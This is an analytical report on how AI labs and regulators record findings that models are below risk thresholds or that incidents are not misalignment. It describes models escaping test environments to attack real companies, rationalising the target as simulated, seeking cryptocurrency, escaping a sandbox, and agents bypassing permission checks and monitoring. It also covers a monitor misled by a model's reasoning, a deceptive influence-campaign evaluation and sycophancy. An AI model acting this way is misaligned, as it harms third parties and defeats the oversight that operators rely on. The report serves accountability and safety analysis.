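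The company handled doubt differently at the lower threshold, CB-1, which concerns help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. It wrote that it was difficult to say with full confidence whether a model had passed CB-1, and treated Mythos 5.1 as if it had. It was also uncertain about CB-2, but treated the model as below that threshold, while restricting access to some biology abilities more tightly than it had for weaker models. Both choices may be sensible, but the test results alone do not explain why the company reached opposite findings when it was uncertain about both thresholds.

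### A score in the danger range

The Mythos 5.1 card also describes a model that scored in the range for a harmful manipulation threshold, but Anthropic did not conclude that the model had crossed it. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations, has two tiers for this risk. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive influence campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can also build relationships, exploit people's trust and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

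To test this, Anthropic put a version of the model with reduced safety training into simulated social media platforms. The model had to run two campaigns, each lasting several weeks, and cope with obstacles such as account bans. One campaign aimed to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and the other aimed to inflame divisions between groups in one country. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts at the hardest version of each. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 24.0 and 23.5 for Mythos 5.

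These scores were in the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2. The company classed the result as inconclusive for two reasons. The model scored at or near the simulation's maximum, so the test no longer clearly separated models near the threshold. Claude also simulated the campaigns' targets, so the test could not show whether real people would come to trust the model or change their minds permanently.

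The second reason is sound, but it would apply to any score. A test without human targets could not show that a model met the whole definition of Tier 2, even if the model scored 32 out of 32 every time. Anthropic could conclude from a low score that a model was probably below the threshold, but a high score would only mean that it needed another test. The company says it is developing a more realistic test and continuing to strengthen its safeguards in the meantime, but it gives no date for the test. It also says the fully trained versions of the model refused to take part in the campaigns.

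Calling a result like this "inconclusive" is more honest than calling it "below", and it lets an auditor see that the question is still open. But the card does not give the range of scores associated with Tier 2, so a reader can't tell whether Opus 5, which scored 23.5 and 26.0, was already in that range, or how far inside it Mythos 5.1 was.

### Mythos 5.2 and the missing number

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) reported that the company's new model had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. In the system card, Anthropic again found the model below both CB-2 and the threshold for automated AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), agrees with the CB-2 finding but disputes the one on automated AI research.

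The biology results that Mowshowitz quotes are similar to those for Mythos 5.1 but higher. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' plans without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In an exercise on bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still overestimated how original its ideas were. These findings need not contradict the black hole results, since a model can be very good at problems whose answers are easy to check and still be bad at judging a laboratory plan.

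Mowshowitz accepts that such a modest improvement probably did not push the model over CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not said what higher number would have. Without one, each new model can score a little better than the last while Anthropic reaches the same conclusion in each new card. Mowshowitz describes the general method: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." Mowshowitz also says this leads to good decisions most of the time, so the objection is less to Anthropic's judgment than to the lack of anything definite for others to check.

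A few days before the review appeared, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz. If Anthropic's threshold was still a sustained doubling, as it had been in September, the central estimate was just below it and the upper one well above. The estimate is too uncertain to rule out that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it can't establish that either, because the speedup also has to last. The positive finding in Anthropic's November filing for investors rested on a forecast about future models, so the filing and the card can differ without either being wrong, but someone who read only the card would get a more reassuring picture.

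### Who signs, and who disagrees

The Opus 4.6 card gives a fairly full account of who made the decision, from the specialist teams that tested the model and an internal team of critics to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive. The account omits what the critics objected to and whether the specialists' report changed as a result. In the corresponding part of the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes only that "we" make the determination. Readers must consult the company's scaling policy to learn that the same two officers are responsible.

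Most of the disagreement visible to readers comes from people outside the chain of command. It includes METR's reservations, the five survey respondents and a chemist who scored Mythos 5.1's usefulness at 0 out of 4, while two colleagues compared the model to a knowledgeable expert. If a member of one of the specialist teams argued that a model had crossed a threshold and lost the argument, an auditor could not learn this from either card's account of the decision.

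Other labs leave at least as much room for discretion, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored do not specify clearly who makes the final decision. A lab with such a framework can publish every test score without outsiders being able to tell who decided that the scores were low enough.

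## How do labs decide and record that odd behaviour is not misalignment?

Before a lab can close a case of odd behaviour, it has to decide why the model behaved that way, and several explanations may fit the same event. This differs from ruling out that a model has crossed a danger threshold, where the lab assesses what the model can do.

In one case from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake. The security blog ai.rud.is points out in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic can't confirm this because it has no monitoring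 record to check.

With a record, investigators could have looked for evidence that separates four rival explanations:

| Explanation | What it means | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty test environment | The set-up led the model into the act. | Other models do the same in that set-up, and the act stops once somebody repairs it. |
| Ambiguous instructions | The model took the act to be allowed. | A clearer instruction stops it. |
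| Ordinary error | The model misread the situation. | It misreads the same evidence in other contexts, and changes course when someone corrects it. |
| Misaligned aim | The model wanted something nobody had asked for. | It pursues the same thing across different tasks, or hides what it is doing. |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. A faulty environment may give a model the chance to do harm, and vague instructions may encourage it, but another model might still have declined. The table also leaves out the possibility that the model used misaligned means to pursue an assigned task. Anthropic eventually settled on that explanation for the most serious anomalies it has published.

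### Three incidents and a first explanation

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days later Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, involving six runs, in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July.

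All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In four runs, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems and got into a security company's database. An unreleased research model got into a third organisation's systems, then stopped when it recognised they were real.

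Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software that runs a test). It reasoned that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they encountered was part of a simulation. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without anyone telling it to.

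Some facts in the same post don't fit this explanation well. Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that its target was real, but carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that if this were the real internet, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was fake, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* described this as a model pursuing its goal after its own reasoning had flagged a problem.

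Anthropic acknowledged in July that the lengths Mythos 5 went to fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed. But it published only six days after finding the incidents, and its explanation relied heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs.

### Testing the false-belief explanation

By 31 August Anthropic had changed its mind. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment failures: recklessness, and motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. In September it published a full assessment, with experiments that directly test the July explanation.

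If a false belief caused the attacks, correcting it should have stopped them. Anthropic's researchers replayed the transcripts from chosen points, changed the evidence shown to the model and counted how often it went ahead. Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger signs that the setting was real raised the share of replays in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time in either case. It gave up its original route in every replay only when told unambiguously that it had reached the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

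The researchers also checked whether Mythos 5 was bad at telling real systems from fake ones. They showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled new evidence as real in about 1% of its actions. A model that couldn't recognise real systems would have done badly both times, whereas Mythos 5 was much less accurate when the answer would have meant stopping.

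Ambiguous instructions explain more of what Opus 4.7 did. Further signs that its target was real made almost no difference, because it already knew this. It engaged with the target in about two-thirds of replays either way. When the researchers added a notice that access was not permitted, the rate fell to about 23%, and in nearly all of those replays the model read data without changing anything. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. None of the original prompts had told the models which systems were off limits. Still, Opus 4.7 questioned whether it had authority in only 1.5% of replays, and when the researchers asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that nobody had.

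The research model looked worse than it had in July. Researchers replayed its run from the point where it had recognised a real company, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. Anthropic now thinks the model's original decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had an aim of its own. Each kept working on the exercise it had been given, and none tried to hide its actions or coordinate with other agents. Weak evidence suggested that Mythos 5's written reasoning did not match its internal state. At 44 of the 234 points where the model referred to a simulation, a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words produced some version of "this is real". Such tools can produce false output, so Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

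The company now thinks the incidents show known forms of misalignment at a severity it had not seen before, and it considers Mythos 5 the most worrying case. It also regrets making strong claims in July about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Outsiders can see which step was wrong because the company had published its reasons as well as the label "operational failure".

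### The incident that the first review missed

The July review had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts and missed a set of them. Anthropic discovered this in August while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate independently. The overlooked set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 got into a third party's systems. That brought the total to seven runs.

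This model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to quit the task, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it, and it tried to quit seven more times later in the run. Anthropic is less concerned about this incident than the others, largely because of these attempts. But the model never questioned whether it had permission to attack the systems it found, and Anthropic has not yet studied this incident as deeply as the others.

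Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million (about 2%), and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

This negative finding is much stronger than the one in July because Anthropic explained where it had looked and its method caught all four cases the company already knew about. But four cases is a small test, and Anthropic did not say how many less serious cases it found.

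Claude may also be unreliable as a reviewer. When Anthropic ran part of its ordinary monitoring system, which also uses Claude, on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. Anthropic's own staff had made a similar mistake in July, when they took the models' account of their beliefs at face value.

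### When is a misconfiguration a full explanation?

Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended. That is probably right, and the missing seal fully explains how the models reached the real internet. It would also explain what they did there if they had had no way of knowing where they were, because a model that attacks a machine it has every reason to think is a dummy has made no choice that needs explaining.

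Mythos 5 had many reasons to think otherwise. It spent part of its run looking for money, including cryptocurrency, which an exercise of this kind would hardly require. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. The research model did, but mostly misread the results. The research model's conduct was also due more to the set-up. When researchers told it that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it ended the task in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was gone.

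Putting several models in the same faulty environment is a good way to separate the environment's contribution from the model's. Anthropic did this with a simulated exercise that had no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1, 31% for Opus 5 and 12% for Sonnet 5. The misconfiguration was the same for all four, so it can't account for the differences between them. The absolute rates are less informative, because the software running the test actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. Any model that concluded it was in a simulation was also correct in this exercise.

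A faulty environment can also cause misalignment. Anthropic has found that models pick up bad habits from training tasks that reward cheating or can't be solved honestly. It uses automated monitors to flag such tasks, and people review each flag. In August it disclosed that reviewers had sometimes wrongly decided not to escalate flagged environments, dismissing them as false positives, which left flawed ones in training for longer. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. It didn't say how many flags reviewers had wrongly dismissed, but during a month-long freeze that began in April it found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

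### From "very low" to "low"

For most of 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as very low. In its sabotage report on Opus 4.6, it called the risk "very low but not negligible". In April it rated the risk very low again for Mythos Preview, although it had seen earlier versions of that model take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, cover them up. It did not think this tendency significantly raised the risk of serious harm. On 25 June Anthropic corrected the summary of the Mythos 5 system card, which had mistakenly given the alignment risk as "low" instead of "very low". It found the first three incidents a month later.

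In its August Risk Report, Anthropic raised the rating to "low" because of recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. These included an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where Mythos 5 acted against real targets after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but it raised the rating to reflect greater uncertainty.

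A lab can think an argument is probably sound and still worry about what follows if it is not. Suppose an argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the chance of a catastrophe is instead 1 in 20. The overall chance is then about 3.5 in 1,000 (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.05), and most of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The incidents gave Anthropic a reason to take that possibility more seriously, because its models had attacked real organisations for months without anyone at the company noticing.

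Mowshowitz thinks "very low" was no longer defensible. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that one of the eight claims in Anthropic's case is that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is "low", and if one part of the risk is low, the total can hardly be very low. As with CB-2, Mowshowitz sees no strict dividing line between the levels.

Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages and documents and asked it to review a draft of the report. In its published review, the model wrote that the change of rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment. Anthropic called the model's criticisms fair. Outsiders therefore have to judge the new rating without the details of that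 incident.

### What Congress asked

Representative Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic about the incidents on 10 August and received a reply two weeks later. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released its logs and had failed to answer most of the questions fully. Among the questions still open, according to Casar, were:

- how often in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorised container, whether Anthropic had told anyone, and which internal systems a compromised model could reach
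- what period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, and whether the three incidents were the only ones
- whether anybody had warned Anthropic of the danger, what the prompts and the models' reasoning contained, and how close a model had come to obtaining money
- which internal rules decide when staff must escalate an incident to the leadership or report it to the government and the victims, and what Anthropic still did not know
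- whether it would guarantee that nothing similar happened again, and whether it would keep pursuing AI that improves itself before it had the safeguards to do so
- whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed odd activity before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was supposed to check the network logs

Anthropic's September assessment dealt with some of these. It disclosed the fourth incident, gave the results of the experiments and released the Mythos 5 transcript. It did not cover the escalation rules or whether anybody had noticed something earlier. In July Anthropic had written that neither it nor Irregular knew about the misconfiguration until the review. That would still be true if someone had seen strange traffic, thought it harmless and closed the matter without learning that the environment was open to the internet.

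Casar cites OpenAI's own report, in which the company acknowledged that an internal team had observed its models' unauthorised communication in late May, almost two months before the disclosure, and that nobody had escalated it as significant. If the team recorded why it thought the activity was unimportant, that record would show whether it had misjudged good evidence or had too little evidence to judge.

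Anthropic may have had fewer chances to notice. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, told Fortune (2026) that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic has since confirmed that it generally checked only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the tests had run. It now uses software that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person.

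### Low severity, published anyway

In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity and reported it "for transparency". Most companies could easily have left it out, and publishing a minor case lets outsiders check what a lab counts as minor.

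The card's summary gives no reason for the "low severity" rating, which seems to describe the consequences more than the conduct. In July, Anthropic had argued that its incidents were less alarming than OpenAI's, partly because Claude had used an open path while OpenAI's models had exploited a vulnerability to get out. By that standard, Mythos 5.1 behaved more like OpenAI's models, though it did much less damage. Anthropic's simulated tests would not have predicted this, because Mythos 5.1 did not try to leave its sandbox in any run.

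A record can keep these questions separate. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* uses two scales to score cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions: how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it tried to hide. Of 44 cases, 25 involved some overreach and some attempt to hide. On such scales, the Mythos 5 incident would score high for overreach and low for deception, which is more informative than calling it "misalignment" or "an operational failure".

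### The testers who thought GPT-4o felt off

An anomaly can also be just an impression. In April 2025, while OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI described what happened next in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The testers were mainly worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter people and agree with them. OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it either. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update despite a few experts' concerns about it. The update, fully released by 25 April, validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later and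 called the launch the wrong decision.

The user trial could not have settled the testers' doubts, because people often like flattery. A sycophantic model and a better one might both have scored well. OpenAI took users' approval as evidence that there was no problem, but it had also trained the model on users' approval. It had added a reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it believes this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

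OpenAI promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users try models early and comment on them. Under these rules, the testers' unease could have stopped the update. OpenAI did not promise to write down its reasons when it overrules its testers.

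Anthropic later made a similar choice with Mythos 5. It trained two versions, one with and one without practice tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not succeed. The version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found that version much more usable. Anthropic released it. At the time, the company had only weak evidence that the tasks helped, and some evidence, which it no longer finds convincing, that they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake, and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusual degree of misalignment.

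## What do AI laws require a company to write down when it finds no serious risk?

The European Union's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to record a finding of no serious risk, and this duty mostly concerns ordinary commercial software. The Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, in areas such as recruitment, education, policing and border control. A provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market, must normally meet detailed requirements for a listed system. It can avoid them by concluding that its system is not high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 6* text, it must then "document its assessment" before selling the system or putting it into service, and give the document to national authorities if they ask.

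The exemption covers systems intended for one of four purposes:

- performing a narrow procedural task
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- preparing for an assessment, for instance by indexing or searching files.

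A system that profiles people, by predicting their reliability or performance at work for example, can never qualify.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret these conditions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for performs a narrow procedural task, but software that scores data, or labels it "useful" or "less useful" for the person deciding, does not. Under the draft, the provider's assessment should state the system's intended purpose, why it falls under a listed use, which condition exempts it and why, and why it does not profile anyone. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026).

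This is a good outline for a record of reasons, because the provider has to explain why the rule seems to apply before explaining why it doesn't. But the reasons concern the system's purpose and need not include test results. According to the draft, a system that meets one condition qualifies even if some risk remains, and the provider does not separately assess how dangerous it is. An authority could therefore find the record complete without knowing whether the system had ever harmed anyone.

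### Registration without reasons

The Act also requires the provider to register an exempted system in an EU database, under the European Commission's *Article 49* text. The original form called for "a short summary of the grounds" for considering the system not high-risk, according to Statewatch's *Annex II*. Anyone looking up a publicly registered system could have read at least an outline of the reasoning.

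In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to abolish this registration. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) presented the change as a way to reduce the burden on providers whose systems do only narrow or procedural tasks. It estimated that the whole package of amendments, of which this was a small part, would save €297 million to €433 million.

The EU's two data protection bodies, EDPB and EDPS (2026), objected that the change would significantly undermine accountability and encourage providers to claim the exemption without justification to avoid public scrutiny. They also warned that it would make it harder for companies buying a system to check it, according to Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

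The final law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept the registration duty but shortened the form. The legislature explains in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* that registration remains "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but should be simpler and more proportionate, and that providers must still document their assessments. On the amended form, in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* text, providers no longer have to give the summary of grounds or the countries where the system is on sale, but they must still name the condition they rely on.

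The public can therefore see that a company claims its recruitment software performs a "preparatory task", but not its reasons. Leaving the reasons out of the form saves the company little work, since it has to write the full assessment anyway and could have copied a few sentences from it. Summaries of the reasons might well have been boilerplate, but a regulator with thousands of entries could still have used them to decide which assessments to request.

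The register contains even less about systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control. Providers enter those in a restricted section, which only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Providers do not have to state there which condition they rely on, so an official has to ask them for even the category of reason.

### A duty that has not started

The documentation duty is not yet in force. Article 6 will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, instead of the original 2 August 2026. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, the date is 2 August 2028. The legislature postponed both dates because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. By October 2026 only one of the standards had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month.

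The start date for the registration duty is less clear. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amending regulation, which postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems but not Section 5, which contains the registration duty. Read literally, that duty has applied since August 2026, although it depends on a conclusion under Article 6 that no provider has to reach yet. The sensible reading is that both duties start together in December 2027.

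Once the duties apply, national market surveillance authorities will be able to demand the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to get round the rules. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, will be able to obtain it through those authorities if they need it for their work. The Act gives no such right to a rejected job applicant who suspects that the software did more than prepare files.

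If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose model, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises that system instead. The office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records, ask staff to explain them and order a company to preserve documents. The power to order preservation could matter a great deal, because Article 6 doesn't specify how long a provider must keep its assessment.

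### What the EU asks of frontier models

None of this applies to a finding like Anthropic's that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold for novel biological weapons, because Article 6 classifies systems by their intended use rather than by what they can do. A separate chapter of the Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains in detail how a provider can comply. Signing it is voluntary, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. European Parliament Research notes that following the code doesn't create a legal presumption that a company has complied with the Act.

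Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory must define risk tiers for its models and explain how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It then writes a Model Report for the AI Office, normally by the time it puts the model on the market. The report must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the model's systemic risks, including the safety margin
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
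- an account of how the company decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' views played a part.

The second item would address Mowshowitz's complaint about Mythos 5.2, that Anthropic never said what result would have changed its mind. A company that takes this item seriously has to commit to an answer before it sees the next model's scores. A company could also write something too vague to be useful, such as "a substantial increase in capability", and the AI Office would have to decide whether to accept it.

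The code also lets a signatory admit uncertainty about a risk in its Model Report, but the signatory must explain why the risk is acceptable despite that uncertainty. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess, and Anthropic's public card classed Mythos 5.1's score on it as inconclusive. The AI Office may have a fuller argument for accepting that risk than the public does, because signatories have to publish only a summary of the report, and only if this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks.

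A company can follow a lighter procedure for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. The new model must not create materially different ways of causing harm, must score no more than negligibly higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, and must have no known design difference that could increase the risk. The company then doesn't need an independent outside evaluation or a published summary of the Model Report, but it must still justify using this procedure.

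The ban on higher scores guards against the "frog-boiling effect" Anthropic warned of, except on benchmarks that both models have saturated.

### How long the reasons last

Signatories must keep descriptions of their evaluations, the results and the safeguards for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments, so they can show the AI Office that they followed the code. They must keep documentation related to serious incidents for at least five years.

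The duty to track key decisions comes closest to a general requirement to record why a concern was not escalated, but the code does not define a key decision. A rule-out at the top threshold surely is one, and a reviewer's dismissal of a single automated flag probably isn't. Many of the most important anomalies fall between the two, such as the unauthorised communication that an OpenAI team noticed in late May and did not escalate.

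The code also lets a company keep this information in different places and compile it when the AI Office asks. That is reasonable for test data, which stays the same whoever compiles it, but riskier for the reasons behind a decision. An explanation that staff assemble from scattered messages two years later, knowing why the regulator is interested, is weaker evidence of those reasons than a paragraph written on the day of the decision.

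The code is better on who was responsible. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories must allocate four kinds of responsibility: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. They must describe the allocation in their safety frameworks, which should remedy some of the vagueness that Stelling and colleagues found. The description would let the AI Office see which role should have made a decision, but not who actually made it in a particular case.

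### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework explaining how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of the risk assessments they carried out under that framework and their results.

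This duty applies whatever the assessments found, even if the model passed. But it requires only a summary, and the company's own framework determines which assessments are done. A company might satisfy the law by reporting in one sentence that the model remained below the threshold, from which an outsider would learn almost nothing about how close it came.

Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, even if the assessment finds no serious risk. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office of another reasonable schedule.

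The law's main record-keeping rule is oddly narrow. If a developer redacts a published document, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety, it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The rule therefore requires a company to keep reasons it wrote down and redacted, but doesn't require it to write them down.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 went much further. It would have required large developers to record the specific tests and results behind any assessment of a model, in enough detail for a third party to repeat the tests. Developers would have had to keep this record for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The record would have included reassuring results as well as worrying ones, and an outsider could have used it to check a company's decision to rule out a risk without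 relying on the company's summary.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The replacement text appears to have dropped the duty to keep records detailed enough to repeat the tests. Developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*).

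Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and resembles the other two laws, but adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), reports that it is the first state law to require them. Audits give a company a practical reason to keep orderly records of its negative findings, since an auditor can't confirm that staff followed a procedure if they left no record of doing so. The strength of that reason will depend on whether auditors ask for closed cases or only for the published framework and the incidents the company reported.

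SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to record its reasons for not calling the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Someone confiding plans for a shooting to a chatbot does not meet this definition.

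### Reporting an incident and explaining a non-incident

The incident-reporting rules in SB 53 and the EU code do not make a company explain why it concluded that nothing reportable happened. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU code's deadlines for an initial report run from two to 15 days, depending on the harm. All these periods start when something reportable has happened and the company knows, or at least suspects, that it has. A company that sincerely concludes that nothing reportable happened therefore sends no report.

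Concluding that no critical safety incident occurred can be difficult under California's law. Most of the law's categories require actual harm, which is usually easy to recognize. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Whoever applies this definition has to decide what counts as deception and how much extra risk is material.

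Suppose an AI agent is working on a large developer's own code. A logging program keeps crashing its task, so the agent switches the program off and works unmonitored for six hours. It mentions the change in a long status report that nobody reads until the next day. Investigators find no damage. They close the case after concluding that the agent was trying to finish its task, that it did not deceive anyone because it reported what it had done, and that the event does not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

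If the company has signed the EU code and all three state laws are in force, these are the documents that must exist:

| Rule | Required document | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 6 | None. The company has not exempted a product from the high-risk list. | Nobody |
| EU code of practice | A record of the decision, if it counts as a "key decision". An updated Model Report, if the event seriously weakens the case for accepting the risk. | The AI Office |
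| California, SB 53 | No note on this event. A summary of any wider assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, which may or may not mention it. | The Office of Emergency Services |
| New York, RAISE Act | Apparently no note on this event, since the amended law follows California's. | Nobody, unless the company wrote one anyway |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Apparently no note on this event, but from 2028 the company needs evidence for its annual audit. | The independent auditor, if the audit extends to closed cases |

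In California, an employee's report could determine whether the case leaves a record. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who work on these risks an anonymous channel for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a violation of the law. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation and response, and share disclosures and responses with its officers and directors at least every quarter. If one of the investigators thought the agent's behaviour was dangerous and used this channel, the same closed case would leave a record that reached the board. It might leave no record if the investigators all agreed that the behaviour was not dangerous, even if they were wrong.

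If the agent had instead written in its status report that the logging program was running normally, that would look much more like deception. If the investigators also thought it revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk, California would be entitled to a report within 15 days. The two cases differ in how somebody interpreted a few lines of text, yet California would receive a report only in the second case, and the first could leave no record for anyone to check.

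A careful company still has reasons to write the note. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. If the company had meanwhile told the public that its monitoring was working well, a dated explanation of why it considered the six-hour gap unimportant would help it rely on that exception. But a plaintiff's lawyer might obtain the note through discovery, and no state law requires the company to take that risk.

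## What must banks, device makers and nuclear plants record when they decide not to report?

When a US company that makes pacemakers learns that its device may have contributed to a patient's death or serious injury, it must decide whether to report the event to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and it must keep its reasoning on file even if it decides not to. Nuclear plants and holders of health records have similar duties, but no state law requires AI developers to keep such records. EU data protection law comes close to requiring them, as does the AI Act's duty to document a finding that a system is not high-risk. In October 2025, however, US regulators told banks that they do not have to record why they decided not to report an unusual transaction, although the regulators had encouraged such records since at least 2006.

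### Medical devices

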